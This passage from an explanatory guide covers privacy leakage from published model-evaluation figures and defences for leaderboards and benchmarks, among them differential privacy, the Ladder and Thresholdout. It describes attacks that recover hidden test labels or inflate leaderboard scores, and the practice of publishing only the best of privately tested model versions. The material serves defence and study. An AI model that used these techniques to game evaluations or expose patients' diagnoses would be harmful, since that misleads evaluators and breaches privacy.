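At a false positive rate of t, recall is Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(t)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUC is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)). For example, the AUC is 0.86 when a = 1.5 and b = 1. The curve contains only two numbers, a and b, however many patients there are.

The smooth curve can misrepresent the model if the scores are far from normally distributed. It also gives no formal guarantee, because adding one patient still changes a and b slightly, and a reader with enough digits could detect the change. Ritchie points out that SVG files, a common format for graphs, store the exact values behind the picture, so those digits may be available even if nobody printed them. A publisher who relies on an image being too blurry to reveal them should export it as pixels.

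### Using a larger test set

A larger test set makes rounding more effective. With 2,000 patients and the same error rates, 600 would be ill and the model would miss 90 of them, so no cell would be small. A recall of 0.85 would fit six different counts of true positives, compared with one when 60 patients were ill. However, only the correct count would fit a recall reported to three decimals. The publisher would therefore still have to round to two decimals, as well as collect and label ten times as many cases.

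A large test set and rounded figures don't guarantee that one person's result stays hidden. The accuracy for these 2,000 patients is 0.885, on the border between rounding to 0.88 and 0.89. If the hospital adds one patient whom the model misclassifies, the printed accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.88. Recall and specificity, which are further from a rounding border, would stay at 0.85 and 0.90.

### Withholding training figures

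Publishers can leave out the training accuracy and the average training loss. This makes membership inference less reliable but does not prevent it, and readers lose a simple check for overfitting. As a compromise, publishers could state that training and test accuracy differ by less than 0.05. Publishing only the final loss is also safer than publishing a loss curve, which can reveal the model's settings.

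### Avoiding reports on nearly identical data

Subtracting an old confusion matrix from a new one gives the matrix for the patients added in between. That difference should follow the same rules as any other table. In the example, 4.5% of patients are false negatives, so before publishing again the hospital would have to add about 220 patients, more than doubling the test set, to expect ten more false negatives.

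The same problem arises when definitions change. Ritchie mentions a new classification of medical cases, which lets readers compare results under the old and new definitions. Researchers would then have to keep using the old classification or accept some risk of leakage.

### Adding noise

Rounding and suppression block particular calculations, while differential privacy limits what any calculation can reveal, even one that uses information the publisher doesn't know about. With Laplace noise, the usual choice, the scale of the noise is the figure's sensitivity (the most that one record can change it) divided by ε. The noise is smaller than 0.69 times its scale half the time, and smaller than three times its scale 95% of the time.

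Replacing one of the 200 patients changes accuracy by at most 1/200, so at ε = 1 the scale is 0.005. For the confusion matrix, replacing a patient can lower one count by one and raise another by one. The total change is at most 2, so each count needs noise with a scale of 2:

| Figure | Exact value | Noise scale | Published value, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.005 | 0.870 to 0.900 |
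| True positives | 51 | 2 | 45 to 57 |
| False negatives | 9 | 2 | 3 to 15 |
| False positives | 14 | 2 | 8 to 20 |
| True negatives | 126 | 2 | 120 to 132 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.007, which is small compared with the 0.023 for the sampling error in any test on 200 patients. It also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows everything about 199 of the patients and thinks the model is equally likely to have been right or wrong about the last one. After seeing the published accuracy, the attacker can be at most 73% sure which it was.

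The noise distorts the count of 9 false negatives much more. The hospital might publish 7 or 12, and occasionally 3 or 15. Recall calculated from the noisy counts would typically be off by about 0.04, almost as much as the sampling error with 60 ill patients. In a test set of 2,000, the same noise would be added to a count of 90 and would have little effect.

Calculations that use only the noisy counts cause no further loss of privacy. The hospital can round the counts to whole numbers, replace negative ones with zero, and derive accuracy, recall and precision from them. If it wants to publish several metrics, it may therefore be better to add noise to the matrix once than to each metric separately.

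Each additional report weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up to a total called the privacy budget. Ten reports at ε = 1 total 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000 and gives practically no protection. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to use ε = 0.1 for each report. The noise scale would then rise to 0.05 for accuracy and 20 for each count, which would make the number of false negatives meaningless. Attribute-Conceal has the same problem with repeated fairness queries.

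When a figure has not changed, the hospital should also print the first noisy value again, which reveals nothing new, and never add fresh noise. The average of 100 noisy versions of 0.885, each with noise of scale 0.005, would typically be within 0.001 of the exact value, close enough to recover the count of 177.

If the hospital publishes many reports on the same patients, it can add noise to the labels instead. This method, called randomized response, flips each patient's label with a probability of 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1. The hospital calculates every figure from the flipped labels and corrects for the known share of flips. Because it flips the labels only once, further reports don't weaken the protection. For 200 patients, this adds a standard error of about 0.068 to the accuracy, ten times as much as Laplace noise adds to a single figure. Randomized response is therefore better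 after about ten accuracy figures. It protects only the labels, not the predictions or other facts about a patient.

### Private AUC across several data holders

Hospitals that train a model together often want to test it on all their patients without pooling the records. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DPAUC*, describe a way to do this for the AUC:

1. Each data holder counts true and false positives and negatives at a fixed list of thresholds.
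2. It adds Laplace noise to every count and sends the results to a central server.
3. The server adds up the counts, draws the ROC curve and calculates the area under it.

The server never sees an exact count, and the noise protects each person's label. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 458,407 records from an online advertising dataset, with 100 thresholds. The exact AUC was 0.7494. The table shows the average result of 100 runs and its standard deviation:

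| Data holders | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7493 ± 0.0002 | 0.7492 ± 0.0005 | 0.7489 ± 0.0008 | 0.7482 ± 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.7481 ± 0.0023 | 0.7456 ± 0.0045 | 0.7389 ± 0.0080 | 0.7262 ± 0.0147 |

Each data holder adds its own noise, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of holders. As expected, the error increased about tenfold with a hundred times as many holders.

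The method needs a very large test set. At ε = 1, Sun and colleagues divide the budget among 400 counts, so the noise on each one has a scale of 400. Half as much noise would give the same guarantee, because changing one label alters only two of the four counts at each threshold. Even then, a noise scale of 200 would make the results useless for a test set of 200 patients. *DPAUC* used far more data, but *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) also tested the method on small datasets and found the AUCs unusable.

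Using fewer thresholds reduces the noise but makes the curve cruder. With ten thresholds and ten data holders, the standard deviation at ε = 1 fell to 0.0006, but the average AUC was 0.725, well below the true value. Fifty thresholds gave 0.7488, the closest to the true value at ε = 1.

Schalk and colleagues designed their method for medical studies. Each hospital adds normally distributed noise to its patients' scores, and the hospitals then fit one binormal curve together. In simulations, the AUC was usually within 0.01 of the exact value, but the error depended heavily on the privacy settings. It also depended on how much the model's score can change from one patient to another, since a more sensitive model needs more noise. Schalk and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study first to check that the result will be accurate enough.

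Encryption avoids the loss of accuracy. An earlier encrypted method took about 1,400 seconds to calculate the exact AUC for 8,000 cases held by eight parties. The 2024 paper reports a close approximation in a few seconds. These methods hide each hospital's data from the others during the calculation, but they don't limit what the finished AUC reveals. For a large test set, a single AUC reveals very little about any one person, so encryption may be enough if the hospitals publish only one AUC.

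### How research facilities check results

Secure research facilities, often called trusted research environments, let approved researchers analyse confidential data but check every result before releasing it. Ritchie explains that textbooks use a minimum count of 3, while most organisations now require 5 or 10, partly as a margin of error and partly to protect against differencing.

Checkers can't write a separate rule for every statistic. Derrick, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC*, sort statistics into 14 groups with similar risks. They call a statistic safe if the answer to three questions is no:

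- Does it pose a risk when numbers are low or values extreme?
- Could someone learn about one person by comparing it with the same statistic for one more person?
- Is there any other reasonable risk?

"Unsafe" means only that someone has to check the result before release. Regression coefficients count as safe, but frequency tables and averages do not. A confusion matrix is a frequency table and accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, so both need checking.

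The rules for ROC curves are less developed. Ritchie's October 2023 guide lists "AUC/specificity curves" as unsafe and not yet classified. The British *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* has chapters on histograms, box plots and survival curves, but none on ROC curves or confusion matrices.

Checkers can still apply the rules for tables, because every point on an ROC curve is a confusion matrix at one threshold. An exact curve fails these rules because its first step represents a single patient. Survival curves also fall in steps, and Derrick and colleagues would release them if every step met the minimum count. By the same rule, an ROC curve for the 200 patients could have at most 20 steps of ten patients each. If each step had to include ten ill and ten healthy patients, the curve could have at most six.

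These checks guard against mistakes by honest researchers, but not against someone who deliberately hides information in a result. Ritchie advises checkers to look through earlier releases only if they suspect that a researcher has requested several nearly identical results. Protection against differencing therefore depends largely on the minimum count and on researchers' own care.

Recent work has focused more on trained models than on their performance figures. *Disclosure control of machine learning models* finds existing guidelines inadequate for trained models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that runs simulated attacks on a model before it leaves the facility. In Dundee, HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* asks researchers to discuss machine learning projects with staff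 from the start. Even if a model passes the simulated attacks, the accuracy figures published with it can still reveal something about the patients in the test set, so those figures need a separate check.

Most British facilities allow exceptions. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, researchers may ask to release a result that breaks the usual rules if it is important, the request is exceptional and they can show that the result discloses nothing about individuals. A finding that a medical model misses 9 of 60 ill patients could well qualify, because the public would learn something about safety from it and readers could not identify anyone without also having the predictions.

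### Duties to publish accuracy

Some publishers must disclose their figures. Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A 2026 amendment changed the dates from which these duties apply. Neither article specifies a number of decimals, so rounded figures seem to comply. It is less clear whether a regulator would accept figures with deliberately added noise, but a provider who adds noise should at least state its scale.

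Article 13 also requires providers to report, where appropriate, the system's performance on specific groups of people. Disclosure and privacy conflict most directly here, because the groups may be small. In the example, the model found 18 of the 24 women who were ill. If the provider publishes the recall of 0.75 for women with the number of ill women, readers can work out that the model missed six, a disclosure that UK LLC's rule would not allow. The provider could instead declare a recall of at least 0.70 for women, which would still warn users that the model works less well for women than for men.

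Limiting the published figures also conflicts with scientific checking. Baygin and colleagues note that reporting guidelines for prediction models and image analysis call for complete metrics, and the consistency tests that catch mistakes in papers work best with exact figures. In their example of a mistake, the accuracy is given as 0.9133, but the other figures imply 0.9150. Rounded to two decimals, the wrong value becomes 0.91, and the test by Fazekas and Kovács would no longer find the mistake because it accepts any true value from 0.905 to 0.915. If a paper's authors may have cut off digits instead of rounding them, the test has to double the margin on each side, so it misses more errors.

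Rounding figures to the nearest 0.05 can hide even large mistakes. If the hospital miscalculated the accuracy for its 200 patients as 0.920 instead of 0.885, the printed figure would be 0.90 in both cases. Adding noise, by contrast, usually produces figures that fit no possible confusion matrix, so a standard consistency test would report an error where there is none, unless the person running it allowed for the noise.

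A publisher can reduce this conflict by giving different readers different levels of detail. A journal's reviewers or a regulator could receive the exact confusion matrix in confidence, run the consistency tests on it and confirm that the published figures follow from it. The public would see only the rounded figures. This requires readers to trust whoever did the checking, and it prevents outsiders from discovering a mistake years later, as they did with the studies of preterm birth. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a small test set of patients, but exact figures are usually the better choice for a large or public one.

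## Limiting leakage from scoring services

Someone who publishes a single figure can check beforehand what it reveals, but a scoring service has to keep answering submissions that other people design. A contest organiser mainly needs a ranking that reflects real performance, while a hospital that tests outsiders' models on its patient data mainly needs to keep diagnoses secret. Some methods achieve only one of these aims.

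### Submission caps, account checks and submitted models

A cap on submissions slows every attack, but its protection depends on the metric. A limit of five submissions a day for 60 days allows 300. If the service scores 4,000 two-class cases by accuracy, a weighted vote of 300 random lists of labels raises the score from 50% to about 61%. If it returns log-loss to five decimals, the batch attack recovers ten labels per submission, or 3,000 of the 4,000.

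The log-loss attack is so fast because services accept probabilities as extreme as 10⁻¹⁵. If an operator clips every submitted probability to between 0.01 and 0.99, the attack can recover only seven labels per submission, or one if the service also reports scores to only three decimals. Clipping has little effect on honest contestants' scores, since a fully confident correct prediction adds 0.01 to the total loss instead of zero.

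Submission caps usually apply to each account, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times as many submissions. Blum and Hardt note that contests typically forbid contestants to hold several accounts, and Zheng mentions that hosts disqualify people who secretly do. These measures do little against separate people who share their scores.

Some operators accept only models, which they run on hidden inputs. This prevents an attacker from just editing a list of labels, and it lets the operator inspect the code. But Aggarwal and colleagues point out that their fixed-output network can be attached to any neural network, which makes the attack look harmless.

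Accepting models also creates a new risk. An attacker who knows one patient's details can submit two models that differ only for inputs with exactly those details. If the accuracy changes, the direction of the change reveals the diagnosis. If the accuracy stays the same, the attacker learns that the patient is not in the test set.

### A separate final test set

Kaggle bases its final ranking on separate, private cases. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), it calculates a private score for every submission but hides it during the contest. Contestants therefore can't use these scores to adjust their submissions, and recovering every public label gives them no advantage on the private cases.

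The labels behind the public scores remain exposed, and the public leaderboard can still mislead people. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives one contestant's full record in a Kaggle contest. The contestant's best public scores were 0.852 to 0.856, but the submission with the best private score, 0.860, scored only 0.844 on the public leaderboard, so choosing the final entry by public score would have discarded the best model.

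A final test set protects the ranking only while its scores stay hidden. If the organiser reuses it for another contest, people can adapt to the scores already released.

### Why rounding is weak

Blum and Hardt's boosting attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n in each score, where n is the number of test cases, so rounding scores to steps of this size or smaller does not stop it. Kaggle's rounding step of 0.00001 would be below this limit for any test set with fewer than ten billion cases.

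If the service scores 4,000 cases and rounds to two decimals, about 53% of random lists still receive a score other than 0.50. The attacker discards the lists that score 0.50 and uses Zheng's version of the boosting attack, which reverses low-scoring lists. After 1,000 submissions, a majority vote of the remaining lists is right for about 67% of cases, compared with 69% for a vote weighted by exact scores.

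If scores were reported in steps of 0.05, almost every random list would receive 0.50. But these steps might also hide an improvement of four percentage points from honest contestants, and an attacker could still work from a list whose score lies on the border between two reported values.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a leaderboard truthful without limiting the number of submissions. The operator first chooses a step size, such as 0.01. For each submission, the service then does the following:

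1. It calculates the accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. It compares this with the participant's last published score.
3. If the new accuracy is higher by more than the step size, it rounds the accuracy to a multiple of the step and publishes it.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

| Submission | Actual accuracy | Accuracy it must exceed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.812 | None | 0.81 |
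| 2 | 0.815 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The participant cannot tell that submission 2 was slightly better than the one before it or that submission 4 was much worse. With a step of 0.01, the published score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the participant makes. This limits how much the participant can learn from the scores, and so how far later submissions can adapt to the test set.

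Blum and Hardt measure success by the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the published score and the true performance of the best submission so far. With a suitable step size, this error is, with high probability, at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Ignoring constants, this expression with 4,000 cases is 0.16 for 1,000 submissions and 0.18 for a million. The corresponding expression for ordinary scoring, √(k/n), is 0.5 after 1,000 submissions. No method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance.

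The guarantee requires a very large test set. Zheng estimates that keeping the leaderboard error to 0.01 takes about a million test cases, and his full formula gives well over ten million for 1,000 submissions. He adds that an organiser with that many labelled cases might do better to release them for training. However, he knows of no attack that does as much damage as the bound allows, so the Ladder may work better in practice.

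Blum and Hardt also describe a version with no step size to choose. It compares a new list with the best one so far, case by case, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the improvement is large enough. For accuracy, a new list that differs from the best one in d predictions must get more than about √d additional cases right. That is about 20 cases if the lists differ in 400 predictions, and about 6 if they differ in 40.

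They tested this version on the 1,785 submissions to Kaggle's photo-quality contest. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth submissions swapped places, and in the public top ten, the fifth to seventh changed order. These changes hardly matter, because only two of the public top ten differed significantly from the leader on the private data. The test showed that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but this contest had too little overfitting to show whether the Ladder prevents it.

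A simulated boosting attack provided that evidence. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven on average set a new record, so the attacker has few useful lists to combine. In the simulation, which used 4,000 public labels, the attack inflated the score by no more than the luckiest random list would, which is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 lists.

### Attacks on the Ladder

The Ladder always publishes a score for an account's first submission, so an attacker who opens a new account for every submission gets the same information as from ordinary scoring. Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so it is twice as large with eight accounts as with one. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard and comparing every submission with those places in turn, which doesn't depend on who submits.

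Zheng also broke the version without a step size. His attacker starts with a list in which half the predictions are 1 and half are 0, then swaps a 1 with a 0 in each submission. A swap changes two predictions. If both become right, the gain of two cases exceeds the threshold of √2, so the service publishes a new score and the attacker learns both labels. Changing a single prediction would not work, because it would gain at most one case, which does not exceed √1. If the labels of 1,000 cases are evenly divided between the classes, 1,000 random swaps would raise accuracy from 50% to about 75%.

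Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack on the original version too. The boosting attack fails because random lists soon stop setting records, so Hardt's attacker uses cases with obvious labels to keep setting them. Suppose the attacker knows 800 of the 4,000 labels. The first submission deliberately gets all 800 wrong. Each later one gets a few more of them right and guesses the other 3,200 at random, which brings its accuracy close to the level needed for a new score. Every new score then shows how good the random guesses were. With a step of 0.01, the 800 known labels are enough for about 20 new scores.

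### The shaky Ladder

Hardt proposes a randomised version called the shaky Ladder. The service adds Laplace noise to both sides of the comparison before deciding whether a submission has beaten the best score by the required margin. If it has, the service publishes the new score with fresh noise added. The attacker can no longer be sure of landing just above the margin, or of how good the random guesses were.

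The noise improves the error bound. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| | Order of the error | 4,000 cases | 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | n^(−1/3) | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Shaky Ladder | n^(−2/5) | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Lower limit for any method | n^(−1/2) | 0.016 | 0.001 |

These figures are useful only for comparing the methods. With 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the settings in Hardt's proof would require each new record to beat the last by about 0.74 in accuracy, so hardly any submission would get a new score. Hardt says he chose these settings to prove the theorem and that they may not suit practical use.

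His simulations suggest that less noise is enough. Noise with a standard deviation three times that of a random list's score, or about 0.024 for 4,000 cases, mostly neutralised a majority-vote attack. The attacker then needs roughly ten times as many scores for the same gain, and the Ladder publishes only a limited number. But noise of this size would also change the order of the leaders in a close contest.

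### Clues in the order of the cases

Limiting the scores does not help if the test inputs reveal the labels. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (Shirali, 2022) studies datasets of film ratings in which a recommender system chose which films to show each user and learned from the responses. If the system switched from comedies to horror films, the user probably disliked the comedies. An attacker who sees the order of the recommendations can therefore guess some ratings.

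One of Shirali's attacks starts from random guesses and uses the returned scores to learn how the share of positive ratings changes over time. On 1,000 simulated ratings, it worked against ordinary scoring, but the Ladder blocked it. The other attack builds a simple model of the recommender and calculates which ratings would best explain its choices. In simulations with ten ratings and full knowledge of the recommender, this attack reduced the error rate by about five percentage points under both ordinary scoring and the Ladder. It did better than chance even on its first submission, before the service returned any scores.

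On real ratings from MovieLens-100k, a standard benchmark, the effect was about one point. Shirali compares this with the roughly three points that the best methods gained over five years. An operator could withhold the order of the ratings, but honest models may need it to make good predictions.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a service that corrects people only when they are wrong. The analyst has a training set, and the service holds a hidden test set, called the holdout. For each model, their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

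1. It calculates the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. It checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, with Laplace noise added to the threshold.
3. If they do not, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knows.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

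If a model's accuracy is 0.83 on the training set and 0.81 on the holdout, the service will probably return 0.83, and the analyst learns only that the two figures are close. If the accuracies are 0.95 and 0.80, the service returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, such as 0.807. The noise prevents the analyst from working out exactly which holdout cases the model got right, so the analyst cannot fit later models closely to those cases.

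Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, with labels chosen at random from two equally likely values, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes by checking which correlated with the labels in both sets. The accuracy measured on an ordinary holdout was then over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting and gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried some information, and the analyst could still use them to build a good model with Thresholdout.

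In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them draw on the budget. But the constants are again so large that the theorem requires about 70 million cases to answer 1,000 queries to within 0.05 with a budget of ten corrections. The experiment used much less noise than the proof requires.

Instead of taking the first estimate from training data, a contest could ask participants to state the accuracy they expect and correct them only if they are far off. Someone who submitted random lists and stated 0.50 would almost always get 0.50 back, which would defeat the boosting attack. However, a participant who repeatedly stated false figures could use up a shared budget and shut the service down for everyone.

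### Truthful scores and secret labels

The Ladder keeps scores accurate but can still reveal individual labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, the step is 0.01 and the published score is 0.80. A new score appears only if a submitted list of predictions gets more than 810 patients right. An attacker who has a list with exactly 810 correct predictions can change the prediction for one patient and submit it. If a new score appears, the changed prediction is right. Otherwise it is wrong, and the attacker can go back to the original list and test another patient.

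The attacker can prepare such a list using cases with obvious labels. They correct these one at a time until the reported score changes, which reveals exactly how many cases the list gets right. A few more corrections then bring the list just short of the next change in score.

Someone who learns only a few bits about a test set cannot use them to inflate a score by much, but even one bit can reveal someone's diagnosis. In Dwork and colleagues' formal treatment, short answers are enough to prevent overfitting, while differential privacy also limits what the answers reveal about any one record.

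Adding noise to every score does not necessarily protect labels either. If the noise never exceeds a known limit, an attacker who chooses the predictions can space the possible scores far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise. But Aggarwal and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between 0 and β, and changing labels from 0 to 1 never lowers it, no single score can reveal all n labels in a test set with certainty once the noise can exceed β/(2n). For log-loss with the usual limit on probabilities and 4,000 cases, this threshold is 0.0043. Even above the threshold, the attacker may still recover fewer labels at a time.

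Laplace noise has no upper limit, so a score never rules out either label. Adding it to every answer can make the scores much less accurate, though. Keeping the total ε at 1 over 300 accuracy scores on 4,000 cases would require noise with a scale of 0.075 on each score. The shaky Ladder and Thresholdout avoid most of this loss of accuracy because they use privacy budget mainly when they release something new. With 10,000 cases and noise of scale 0.01 on its corrections, Thresholdout can make 50 corrections at a total ε of 1, however many other queries it answers.

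| Method | Keeps scores truthful | Keeps labels secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Only slows inflation | Only slows recovery |
| Separate final test set | Yes, for the final ranking | Not for the public cases |
| Rounding to 1/√n or finer | No | Only slows recovery |
| Ladder | Yes, with a large test set and one account per person | No |
| Shaky Ladder | Yes, with a large test set | Yes, within its privacy budget |
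| Thresholdout | Yes, until its budget runs out | Yes, within its privacy budget |

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Operators of AI benchmarks often keep test data private but report scores on the same data for years. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers acknowledged that this risked overfitting.

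With so many scores, chance alone could produce a misleading winner. If 10,000 unrelated systems could each solve 30% of tasks on average, we would expect the luckiest to solve about 48 on a 100-task test. Real systems tend to fail on the same tasks, so the actual effect is probably much smaller.

Repeated private testing can also inflate scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes and has no hidden labels to recover. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies could test several versions of a model privately, withdraw the weaker ones and publish only the best score. If a company tested ten equally good versions, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The paper calls for a strict, public cap on private versions, a ban on withdrawing results, and disclosure of how many versions each company tested.

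The Ladder relies on new records soon becoming rare, as they do when a benchmark reports a single score. Many benchmarks now report results on several tasks at once, which weakens this protection because a submission can set a record for one combination of tasks while falling behind on others. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the size of the test set needed for accurate best scores can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

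They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two language models, and the attacker combined the rules by majority vote. The benchmark returned either new records in the average score, or the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The table shows how often the attacker came first on the reused test cases but not on fresh ones:

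| Benchmark | Submissions | Only records in the average | Task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which updates its results only when a noisy test indicates that a submission is clearly better under some weighting of the tasks. They do not know how often the problem arises in ordinary development. They cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting, but warn that experience with single-score leaderboards may not carry over to benchmarks with many criteria.
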